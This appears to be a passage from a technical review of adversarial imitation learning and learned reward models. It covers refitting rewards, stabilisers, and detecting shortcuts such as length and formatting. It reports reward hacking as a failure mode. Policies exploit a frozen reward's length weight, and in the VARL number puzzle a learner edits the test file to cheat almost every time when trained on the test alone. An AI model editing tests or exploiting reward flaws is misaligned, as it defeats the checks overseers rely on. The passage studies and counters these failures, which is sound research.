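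In tests on simulated robots, where the reward model received only camera images, all the methods came close to the expert at walking. At lifting an object, plain GAIL learned nothing, GAIL with heavily altered training images learned slowly, and the positive-unlabelled version came close to the expert. The positive-unlabelled version also did much better than GAIL at stacking blocks, although it didn't master the task. During the lifting experiment, GAIL's discriminator became less and less likely to correctly classify demonstrations it hadn't trained on, while the positive-unlabelled version's discriminator continued to classify them all correctly.

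When η was too low, the classifier labelled nearly everything a failure, and when it was too high, nearly everything a success. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting, but Xu and Denil say the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. It should also rise as the learner improves, but they kept it fixed. The method suits tasks with a clear idea of success, but it suits imitating style less well, because a correct answer in the wrong style is a failure to imitate.

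### A reward made of eight named features

Wiliński and colleagues limit what the reward can depend on by choosing its inputs. Their method, PARED (projected alignment reward estimated from demonstrations), describes each answer with eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model (Gemma 3 27B), the proportions of five topics, and the length in tokens. A logistic classifier takes these features, their squares and their pairwise products, and predicts the probability D that the answer came from the expert. The reward is the logarithm of this probability, log D.

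GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for adults and children. Each audience has its own classifier, but a single policy serves both. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each trained policy against the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. The table gives win rates, excluding ties.

| Training | From the original model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | – |
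| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores only | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | – |
| PARED, 500 demonstrations | 64.6% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED works best after supervised fine-tuning. When it started from the original model, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning and no better than maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. When it started from the fine-tuned model, it added nearly seven points, while maximising that average made the model worse. Its lead over DPO is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap.

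The pattern didn't hold for a second learner, Gemma 3 4B. PARED reached 61.8% after fine-tuning, up from 50.1%, but maximising the two scores reached 75.9%. On a different set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, the Qwen model reached 71.7% using PARED without fine-tuning and 66.6% using PARED with it, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone. The best starting point therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

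Wiliński and colleagues also used the reward to choose the best of 16 answers from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. They first measured how well the reward separated that model's answers from new demonstrations, using AUC, the chance that a random demonstration scores higher than a random answer from the model (0.5 means no separation). The AUC was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children, yet the chosen answers beat randomly chosen alternatives only 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children. The candidates were often similar, so the best was often little better than the rest.

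Another reason may be that different models wrote the two sides of the comparison. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sides, one with the audience instructions and one without, the AUC fell from about 0.87 to 0.68. Much of the original separation may therefore have come from differences between the two models, which can't help rank answers from only one of them. This supports Sun and van der Schaar's decision to use two versions of the same model.

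### Frozen and refitted rewards

To test the effect of refitting, Wiliński and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Qwen model twice from the same starting point. In one run they froze the classifier after its first fit, and in the other they refitted it for every new batch of answers. Each refit gave half the weight to the initial data and half to answers from the last 30 steps, together with their matching demonstrations.

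| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Final AUC | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The frozen classifier had large positive weights on length, and the policy exploited them by writing nearly three times as much as the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. In a direct comparison, the policy with the refitted reward beat this one 84.2% of the time. Ye and colleagues' frozen reward was a full language model and produced the same runaway length, so the problem isn't limited to eight-feature classifiers.

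An AUC below 0.5 is a warning because the learner is outscoring the expert on a measure of how much an answer resembles the expert's. In the running example, the reward fitted against the starting learner has an AUC of 0.81 at first. If the learner matched the expert, the AUC would be 0.50. For the later learner, which gives answer a 85% of the time, the AUC is 0.43 because the reward is still highest for answer a. An AUC of 0.076 means that a demonstration outscored a learner sample in fewer than 8 pairs out of 100. A low AUC might be a good sign only for a method like D-REX, which is meant to produce something better than the demonstrations, and even then somebody needs to check the behaviour itself.

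An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the learner matches the expert. In the refitted run, the maximum mean discrepancy between the learner's and the expert's features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 while the AUC stayed close to 0.5. The permanent half-weight on initial data may have contributed, since it keeps correcting for the learner's initial behaviour after that behaviour has changed, but no experiment tested this.

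Refitting mattered much less when the reward couldn't use length. These are the win rates against the original model:

| Features | Starting point | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | Fine-tuned model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Fine-tuned model | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Without length, the differences are about one point, well within the margin of error. Even with length, the run from the original model didn't produce runaway answers, and a direct comparison of its frozen and refitted versions was inconclusive. Fine-tuning may have made the frozen reward more fragile, because the fine-tuned learner was already close to the demonstrations (the AUC began at about 0.52) and the first fit had only small differences to learn from.

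### When to refit

A reward that only selects among existing answers can stay frozen until the model writing them changes. For policy training, an engineer should set aside some demonstrations and regularly compare their scores with those of fresh learner samples on the same prompts. The AUC should fall towards 0.5 as the learner improves. The reward should be refitted when the AUC gets close to 0.5, or sooner if an easily exaggerated feature such as length moves away from the expert's average. If the AUC is clearly below 0.5, the engineer should pause policy training until the reward has been refitted, and may need to go back to an earlier version of the policy.

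The next step is to check the refitted reward on the held-out demonstrations. If it again separates them from the learner's behaviour, training can continue. If it can't, the reward model has no reliable difference left for the learner to train on, and the options are to stop or to give the reward model better features. Where refitting takes as little compute as PARED's logistic regression, it makes sense to refit on every batch and use the AUC only as a warning.

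## Training the policy and the reward together

Refitting the reward while the policy trains turns the optimisation into a two-player game. Reward updates widen the gap between the expert's and the learner's scores, policy updates narrow it, and each update changes the problem the other has to solve. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward stays fixed, so a rising score means progress. Here the learner's average score can fall even as its behaviour gets closer to the expert's, because the updated reward penalises a mistake that the earlier one did not.

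### A game that goes round in circles

Suppose the expert turns left 60% of the time and right 40%, and the learner starts by turning left 80% of the time. Let q be the learner's probability of turning left, and w the score for left minus the score for right. The plain reward gap is (0.6 − q)w. In each round, the reward model takes a gradient step of size 1, which adds 0.6 − q to w. The policy then takes a step of size 1 on its expected score, which adds the new w to q.

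| Round | w | q | q with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty, the learner returns to its starting point after six rounds and repeats the cycle forever. It matches the expert in rounds 1 and 4 but doesn't stay there, because the two actions still have different scores.

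The six policies keep cycling, but they average exactly 60% left, so a mixture of them matches the expert, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use averaging when training the reward, by fitting each new reward against all the policies so far. In theory, if both sides have no regret, meaning that over many rounds no single fixed choice would have done noticeably better, the average policy approaches an equilibrium of the game, but the latest policy may not.

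Cutting the reward step to 0.1 lengthens the cycle to about 20 rounds but leaves the swings just as wide. Step size matters more if the policy and the reward update simultaneously, each using the other's old value. The swings then grow by 41% a round with steps of 1 and by 0.5% with steps of 0.1.

The last column of the table shows the results with a KL penalty, weighted at 0.1, for departing from the starting policy. The swings die out and the learner settles at 60%, even though the penalty pulls it towards 80%, because w settles at about −0.10, which balances the pull.

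### When one side learns too fast

If the discriminator learns much faster than the policy, its output D falls close to 0 for everything the learner does, and GAIL's reward hardly changes in that range. The log-odds still vary there, but a discriminator this confident may have memorised the demonstrations, in which case differences in the log-odds have little to do with how good the learner's behaviour is.

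If the reward model learns too slowly, the policy has time to find its errors and exploit them before the next correction. A frozen reward is the extreme case. These are the signs to look for in the training logs:

| Curve | Reward too fast | Reward too slow | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on held-out demonstrations and fresh learner samples | Stays near 1 | Falls below 0.5 | Swings around 0.5 |
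| Learner's average score | Flat and low | Climbs past the demonstrations' | Rises, then drops after refits |
| Spread of GAIL rewards within a prompt | Almost none | Still wide | Comes and goes |
| Length, or KL from the reference policy | Hardly changes | Keeps growing | Goes up and down |
| Separate test of quality | Flat | Improves, then gets worse | Repeatedly gained and lost |

An AUC near 1 is normal at the start, and is a warning only if it stays there while the learner fails to improve. The reward model's loss is harder to interpret, because a pairwise loss stuck near 0.69 could mean either that the learner matches the expert or that the reward model has stopped learning. Training a new reward model from scratch on the same samples helps to distinguish these cases. If the new model can separate held-out examples, the old one had stopped learning.

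### Stabilisers

Most of the standard remedies keep the discriminator from becoming too confident. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared them by training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks. They varied dozens of settings at random and examined how well the best configurations performed with each choice. This matters because a stabiliser can look good or bad depending on the other settings.

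| Stabiliser | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't enlarge the difference between two inputs | Best overall |
| Gradient penalty | Adds a cost when the size of the output's gradient departs from a target, usually 1 | Slightly behind |
| Dropout | Randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training | Level with gradient penalty |
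| Weight decay | Penalises large weights | Level with gradient penalty, at far higher strengths than usual |
| Entropy bonus on the discriminator | Rewards outputs near 0.5 | Needs a very low learning rate |
| Replay | Stores earlier learner samples for the discriminator | Largest stores did best |

Spectral normalisation is one example of how these limits prevent saturation. If a demonstration and a learner sample are 0.1 apart, a normalised network with ordinary activation functions can give them log-odds at most 0.1 apart. It might output 0.51 and 0.49, whereas an unrestricted network could output 0.99 and 0.01.

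On the four easiest tasks, the agents did very well without any explicit stabiliser. This contradicted an earlier study's conclusion that methods reusing old experience need a gradient penalty. Without a constraint inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, which is 100 to about 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy's reinforcement learning. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this low rate itself acts as a stabiliser.

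Human demonstrations needed more regularisation than demonstrations from a trained agent, and worked better with smaller discriminators and lower learning rates. This may be because the discriminator can memorise human habits more easily. But only two of the ten tasks used human data. On those two, a positive-unlabelled loss did better than spectral normalisation.

The study also found that agents that began as clones of the expert usually got worse at once, because the discriminator that supplied their reward and the value estimates both started from random weights. In the end, cloning helped very little. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in their language-model experiments by training the reward model during the learner's initial fine-tuning. The 2021 rankings may not carry over to language models, whose reward models are far larger and start from pretrained weights.

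### A fast policy and a slow reward

The low discriminator learning rates fit an older idea from optimisation theory, that of letting one side of a coupled problem change much faster than the other. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the likelihood objective. Each round of its algorithm has four steps.

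1. Compute the soft Q-value of every action under the current policy and reward. This is the expected future reward plus an entropy bonus.
2. Set the new policy's action probabilities in proportion to exp(Q).
3. Sample one expert trajectory and one from the new policy.
4. Take a small gradient step that raises the reward of the expert's trajectory relative to the learner's.

The exact likelihood gradient requires samples from the best policy for the current reward. The learner's policy lags behind the best policy, so the gradient in step 4 is biased. The proof relies on keeping this lag small. With a fixed reward, each policy update multiplies the error in the Q-values by at most the discount factor γ, while each reward update adds an error proportional to the size of its step. If γ is 0.9 and each reward update adds 0.01, the error settles at no more than 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1. Making the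 reward step ten times smaller lowers this bound to 0.01, but learning the reward then takes longer.

The theorem's best compromise is a reward step proportional to 1/√K, where K is the total number of rounds. The average policy lag and the average squared gradient then both shrink at least as fast as 1/√K, so making that bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

The theorem assumes that Q-values are exact, that the reward model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly, and that the effect of the starting state fades exponentially under every policy. Under these conditions, training approaches a stationary point. This point is the best possible reward only if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

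Exact Q-values are the hardest assumption to meet. The 2022 experiments replaced them with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates Q with neural networks. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, points out that this practical version therefore has no convergence guarantee. It proves that a version with approximate Q-values, which updates the value network once per reward update and uses a different step size for each, gets within ε of the best reward. However, the proof requires extremely wide two-layer networks, and the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error could take 256 times as many. The proof is useful for showing that the approach can work, but the number of steps is too large to be a practical guide to how long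 to train.

### Trust region reward optimisation

The two-speed theorem describes averages over a whole run, so a single reward update can still make the imitation worse. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent this. Their theoretical method alternates between two steps.

1. Train the policy to the optimum for the current reward.
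2. Hold that policy fixed and choose the new reward that maximises the reward gap minus C times the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair.

They prove that the resulting likelihood of the demonstrations is at least as high as the value step 2 maximises, up to an entropy term that is constant during that step. Leaving the reward unchanged gives exactly the current likelihood, so the likelihood cannot fall from one round to the next. The proof requires exact policy optimisation, a finite number of actions and bounded rewards.

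The guarantee is correct, but C is so large that a method that followed it literally would never update its reward. On CartPole, a simple balancing task with two actions, C is about 111,374 when rewards are between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9. If no reward changes by more than ε, the reward gap can grow by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε, while the penalty can reach 111,374ε. The best choice in step 2 is therefore to change nothing. This is true for any discount factor and any number of actions, since C always exceeds 2/(1 − γ).

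The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), uses an adjustable penalty. PIRO measures the change in reward on a sample of demonstrations and learner behaviour. If the change is more than 1.5 times a target, it multiplies the penalty's weight by 1.5, and if the change is less than the target divided by 1.5, it divides the weight by 1.5. It also replaces exact policy optimisation with a limited amount of soft actor-critic training. The guarantee no longer holds with these changes, but the algorithm works much better. On CartPole, the adaptive version finished with a score of 313.6, compared with 19.1 using the theoretical C.

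Chen and colleagues tested PIRO on nine simulated tasks, with one demonstration for each except the pen task, which had ten. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | Two-speed method | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Medium ant maze | 26.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
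| Turning a pen by hand | 1,063 | −9 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO beat the best baseline on every task except Hopper, and its learning curves were generally steadier. It still fell far short of the expert on the medium maze and the pen. Some baselines may be weaker than they should be. Zeng and colleagues reported 3,016 for GAIL on Humanoid with a single demonstration, six times the figure here, although differences in software could explain part of the gap.

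It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. The listed settings use only one reward step per round, and at the start of that step the reward hasn't changed yet, so there is nothing to penalise. With no penalty and one update each to the policy and the reward, PIRO reduces to the two-speed method.

### The cost of exploration

Every new reward also gives the policy a new reinforcement-learning problem, which may be much harder than the original imitation task. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and chooses left or right at each level, and the expert always goes left. Every reward is zero except at the leaves. Suppose the reward model correctly gives 1 to the expert's leaf but also gives 1 to another leaf by mistake. The learner doesn't know where the rewards are, so it may have to search the whole tree, which has 1,048,576 leaves if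 there are 20 levels. The mistake may then be at a different leaf in the next reward.

Most of this search is unnecessary, because the demonstrations already show which states matter. One remedy is to start the learner from states the expert visited. If it starts one step above the expert's leaf, it has two actions to try. Once it knows the better one, it can start a level higher, and 40 trials are enough for the whole tree. A language model can easily continue from part of an expert's answer, but Wu and colleagues note that nobody can reset a robot to the middle of a backflip.

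A second remedy adds expert trajectories to the stored experience that the policy trains on. This sped up learning on all four simulated robots tested. Orsini and colleagues had found only very small gains from the same idea, and on Humanoid even one expert step for every 256 learner steps significantly hurt performance. They suspected that the discriminator had overfitted the demonstrations and scored them too highly. In the tree, adding expert data doesn't remove the search either, because the learner still has no evidence that the unexplored branches are bad.

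Wu and colleagues favour pessimism as the remedy. They train the policy with algorithms from offline reinforcement learning, which learn from recorded data and give low values to actions that the data doesn't contain. In the tree, going right gets a low value before the learner has tried it. The learner still acts in the environment, and its trajectories join the stored data, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

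In an ant maze, this approach reached 97% of the expert's performance. Behaviour cloning reached 74%, and ordinary reinforcement learning with expert data reached 21%. On the four robot tasks, 14 of 16 combinations of task and offline algorithm reached 90% of the expert's score sooner than the ordinary method did. Both exceptions were on HalfCheetah. The robot experiments used about 64 demonstrations per task, so they don't show how pessimism works with only one or two. Staying close to the expert may also be the wrong strategy for a learner that can't reproduce the expert's actions and needs another route to the same goal.

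### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the alternation by training a single function, Q(s, u), that determines both the policy and the reward:

π(u | s) = exp(Q(s, u) − V(s)),

r(s, u) = Q(s, u) − γ × (average of V over the next states),

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, u)) over all actions.

Suppose turning left has a Q of 2 and turning right has a Q of 0, and turning left leads to a state where two actions each have a Q of 1. That state has a V of 1.69. With γ at 0.9, the policy turns left 88% of the time, and the reward for doing so is 2 − 0.9 × 1.69 = 0.48. Changing Q changes the policy and the reward together, so the policy is always the best one for the current reward.

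Training maximises

(average of φ(r) over demonstrations) − (1 − γ) × (average of V over starting states).

Here φ is a concave function that restrains the reward, for example by subtracting a multiple of its square. The V term serves the same purpose as the learner samples, because it lowers the Q-values of actions that the current policy favours. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q, so any local maximum is also a global one and there is no adversary to train against. The proof assumes that the value of each state-action pair can be adjusted freely, so it doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network.

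If φ leaves the reward unchanged, the V terms cancel along each demonstration and the objective becomes the average of log π(u | s), with later steps discounted, which is behaviour cloning. IQ-Learn therefore adds to behaviour cloning by restraining the reward. This restraint links the value of an action to the value of the state it leads to.

V can be computed exactly only when the actions are discrete, as a language model's tokens are. With continuous actions, the method needs a separately trained policy, which can lag behind Q again. Zeng and colleagues found IQ-Learn unstable in their robot experiments, and reported the original paper's scores for two tasks where they couldn't reproduce them. They also used IQ-Learn and their own method to recover rewards from a simulated ant, then trained an ant with disabled legs on each reward. The ant scored −1 with IQ-Learn's reward and 188 with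 theirs. They attribute the low score to the IQ-Learn reward's dependence on how the original environment behaves.

A recent application to chip design is more encouraging. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) chose IQ-Learn to avoid unstable adversarial training. They compared its reward with one trained with a pairwise loss to score the expert's position for each component above a random legal position. They measured accuracy by how often each reward scored the expert's position highest among several alternatives.

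| Chip design | Untrained reward | IQ-Learn | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training design | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Second training design | 0.04 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| New, similar to the first | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| New, very different from the second | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The pairwise reward was nearly perfect on familiar designs, but on the very different design it was no better than an untrained reward, while IQ-Learn kept some of its accuracy. Policies trained on IQ-Learn's reward also ranked higher on most measures of chip quality across the unseen designs. However, the pairwise method used random positions as its losing examples, so these results don't show how IQ-Learn would compare with a reward refitted against the learner's own placements.

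## Checking which differences the reward has learned

A stable training run can still produce a reward for the wrong thing. Any contrastive loss improves when the reward model finds a difference between the demonstrations and the learner samples, and it improves just as much if the difference is unrelated to the task. Such a difference is called a shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity and confident phrasing among the common shortcuts in language-model rewards. In robotics, shortcuts are often visual, such as lighting or camera position.

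### Two shortcuts worked out by hand

Suppose one camera films the expert from the left of a workbench and another films the learner from the right. The expert lifts a block in 90% of attempts and the learner in 30%. If the discriminator receives only whether the lift succeeded, its best output D is 0.75 for a success and 0.125 for a failure, so the learner earns more reward by lifting the block. If it also receives the camera angle, it can output 1 for every demonstration and 0 for every learner sample. The AUC is then 1, but the learner's successes and failures both score 0. Refitting doesn't help, because the learner can't move the camera.

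A language model can change its formatting, which leads to a different failure. Suppose the expert in the running example uses bullet points in 99% of answers and the learner in 1%, regardless of which answer they give. Using bullet points then adds 4.60 to the log density ratio, and omitting them subtracts 4.60.

| Answer | Score without bullets | Score with bullets |
|---|---|---|
| a | −3.34 | 5.85 |
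| b | −4.60 | 4.60 |
| c | −6.99 | 2.20 |

Adding bullets to answer c raises its score by 9.19, whereas switching from c to a raises the score by only 3.65. The AUC is above 0.99, compared with 0.81 without the formatting difference, so the reward looks better by that measure. Refitting helps here because bullets stop affecting the score once the learner uses them as often as the expert.

### How easily language models can be told apart

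When the demonstrations come from a different language model, shortcuts are easy to find. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat models had written an answer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with parts of the text removed or rewritten.

| Text the classifier received | Accuracy |
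|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Only the formatting | 73.1% |
| Only the words, in random order | 88.9% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 58.1% |

Controlling for length and formatting lowered accuracy only slightly. With four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary answers, 93.0% under instructions to write one short paragraph, and 91.4% under instructions to avoid formatting. A high AUC at the start of training is therefore almost guaranteed when one model imitates another, and is weak evidence about quality.

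Fine-tuning the learner on the demonstrations first should remove some of these differences. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%.

### Irrelevant objects in robot images

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied shortcuts in GAIL using simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. Like Xu and Denil, they argue that the discriminator relies more on irrelevant features as the learner improves.

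In one test, the arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay on the table. The GAIL discriminator memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise each one without using anything the arm did. It gave 25 new demonstrations a D below 0.5, wrongly classing them as the learner's. When Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, the same method did much better.

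Their own method, TRAIL, uses images that contain no task behaviour:

1. Take the first 10 frames of each expert and learner episode, before the arm has done anything useful.
2. Train the discriminator on the full data as usual.
3. Measure its accuracy on the early frames. Anything that separates these frames must be a shortcut, so if accuracy is 50% or more, reverse the loss on them.

The table gives approximate scores out of 200. Both methods also restarted an episode when the discriminator's score suggested that the learner was succeeding, which kept successes rare among the samples labelled "not from the expert". Augmentation means randomly changing properties of the training images, such as their brightness and rotation.

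| Task | Augmentation | GAIL | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

When extra blocks were present, TRAIL also needed augmentation. Spectral normalisation, the best stabiliser in Orsini and colleagues' tests, helped GAIL slightly but didn't solve this task. The discriminator has to use the red block's position to detect a lift, so a general restriction can't stop it from using the other blocks' positions too.

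TRAIL also worked when the expert's gripper was a different colour from the learner's. But it can remove only shortcuts that appear in the early frames. If the human operator moves the arm more jerkily than the learner, that difference appears later, and the discriminator can still use it.

The expert and learner videos in *SeMAIL* (2023) had different backgrounds, a case much like the camera example. An ordinary discriminator gave the learner's behaviour scores near 0, while one limited to the robot's body gave it scores near 0.5.

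### The discriminator bottleneck

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) limits how much information the discriminator receives about each input. An encoder turns the input into a probability distribution over short codes, and the discriminator trains on a code drawn at random from that distribution. A KL penalty keeps these distributions close to a fixed one, which limits how much information a code can carry about its input. Telling two equally common sources apart perfectly takes one bit, so a limit below one bit makes this impossible. The method adjusts the penalty's weight during training to keep the information near the limit.

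Peng and colleagues trained a simulated human figure to copy single motion-capture clips. The table gives the average error in joint angles, in radians.

| Reward | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck, gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
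| Hand-designed | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck made more difference when the only demonstration was a video of a simulated runner. GAIL failed to learn to run from it, but the bottleneck version succeeded. The bottleneck version's discriminator responded mainly to the parts of the image around the runner, while GAIL's response was less organised. Fixing the penalty's strength too low gave results no better than GAIL's, and fixing it too high made learning faster at first but led to worse final results.

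A bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator can use but doesn't ensure that the information is relevant. Memorising 100 block layouts takes a lot of information, so a tight limit should discourage it. Camera angle takes at most one bit, so the discriminator could still encode that and nothing else. Żołna and colleagues similarly warn that strong regularisation can make the problem worse when the shortcut is easier to learn than the skill.

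### VARL

Some tasks have an automatic test of correctness but no test of style. In *Right in the Right Way*, published in July 2026, Damani and colleagues combine such a test with a discriminator trained on demonstrations. They call the method VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The reward for an answer is

R = (1 if it passes the test, otherwise 0) × g(D),

where g turns the discriminator's output into a reward. The discriminator trains only on learner answers that pass the test.

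The choice of g matters more here than in ordinary GAIL, because a wrong answer always gets a reward of zero. The table applies the four candidates to the running example, assuming that a, b and c are all correct.

| g(D) | a | b | c | Range | Related divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.25 | 0 | −2.40 | Any number | Reverse KL |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0 upwards | One half of Jensen–Shannon |
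| √(D/(1 − D)) | 1.87 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 upwards | Squared Hellinger |
| D | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 to 1 | Vincze–Le Cam |

With the log-odds, the correct answer c gets a reward of −2.40, so the learner would do better to give a wrong answer. The second and third functions avoid this but have no upper limit, so a few answers with D close to 1 can dominate a policy update. VARL uses D itself as the reward.

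Damani and colleagues argue that multiplication makes correctness the main objective. This is true of any single answer, but a learner can still trade correctness for style across many answers. Passing every time with an average D of 0.3 earns the same average reward as passing 60% of the time with an average D of 0.5.

| Task | Measure | Before | VARL | Training on the test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
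| Fixing bugs | Programs that pass | 50% | 65% | Similar accuracy, but rewrites whole functions |
| Writing stories | Wins against a human story | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, but less variety |
| Number puzzle with a flawed test | Puzzles really solved | 20% | 60% | Cheats almost every time |

For bug fixing, the demonstrations were 22,000 human repairs, which usually change only a small part of a program. The prompt included an instruction not to rewrite the code from scratch, but the learner came to do so anyway when trained on the unit tests alone. With VARL, its edits stayed close in size to human ones. Training on the discriminator alone also produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues explain that the demonstrations show the size of an edit directly, but its correctness only implicitly. A high score for resembling the expert is therefore weak evidence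 that the work is correct.

Stories can't be tested for correctness, so training instead used a Gemini model's preference between the learner's story and a human one. GPT-5.5 judged the final results. When the learner was trained on Gemini's preference alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. With VARL, the stories stayed much closer to the human mix of styles.

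The discriminator in that experiment read short descriptions of each story, which Gemini wrote under headings such as plot, characters and style. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied on length. The learner's stories then swung between long and short, and Gemini preferred them less often. The descriptions hid superficial differences, but they also included Gemini's opinion of each story's coherence and originality. Some of the improvement may have come from those opinions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

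In the number puzzle, the learner combines three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test, which it can edit to cheat. The model o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained this cheat. VARL's cheating rate rose briefly around step 30, then fell, ending at about 1%. Replacing the discriminator with a KL penalty left cheating above 96% at every penalty strength tried. A cheating answer can reuse most of the wording of an honest one, so a penalty on token probabilities barely affects it.

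The discriminator can discourage cheating even though 10% of the demonstrations cheat, because its output depends on how common cheating is in the demonstrations relative to the learner's answers. If 90% of the learner's passing answers cheat, the best D is 0.1 for a cheating answer and 0.9 for an honest one. But this pressure should disappear once the learner's cheating rate falls to 10%, so it can't explain a final rate of 1%. Perhaps the learner's edits to the test looked different from o4-mini's. The result is encouraging, but it would be unwise to rely on it when most of the demonstrations cheat.

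Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked about as well for bug fixing, but did worse in the number puzzle because an answer that cheated still earned the full point for passing. VARL also needed several stabilisers, including stored learner samples and pausing discriminator updates whenever the discriminator's accuracy reached 80%. Damani and colleagues say these reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

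### A checking procedure

An engineer can look for shortcuts with five tests, ideally before the policy trains on the reward and again afterwards.

1. Compare the AUC on training demonstrations with the AUC on held-out ones, using fresh learner samples for the same prompts. A large drop means that the reward model has memorised its training data. If both are near 1, it has found a difference that generalises, but the difference may still be irrelevant.
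2. Plot the score against each suspect feature, such as length or image brightness, and measure how well that feature separates the data by itself. If length alone gives almost the same AUC as the reward model, the reward may be measuring little else. This isn't proof, because longer answers may also be better.
3. Build matched pairs that differ in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model rewrite an answer, for example with more jargon but at roughly the same length, and compares the two scores. A large change in score for an irrelevant edit identifies a shortcut. It's safer to have the same model rewrite both versions, so that its own habits appear in each.
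4. Score several of the learner's answers to one prompt and check whether the better ones score higher. If they don't, the reward can recognise the expert but can't guide the learner. As Wiliński and colleagues found with PARED, a high AUC can go with only a modest benefit from choosing the top-scoring answer.
5. Measure quality with something that played no part in training, such as human raters or a new set of unit tests. If the reward rises while this measure stays flat or falls, the policy is exploiting the reward.

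In the matched pairs, the size of the change in score matters as well as its direction. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a simulated tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. They took recorded expert moves and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The score, D, fell every time the distance grew, which is the right direction because staying near the ball is good play. But D ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the trained agent mostly drifted passively towards the centre.

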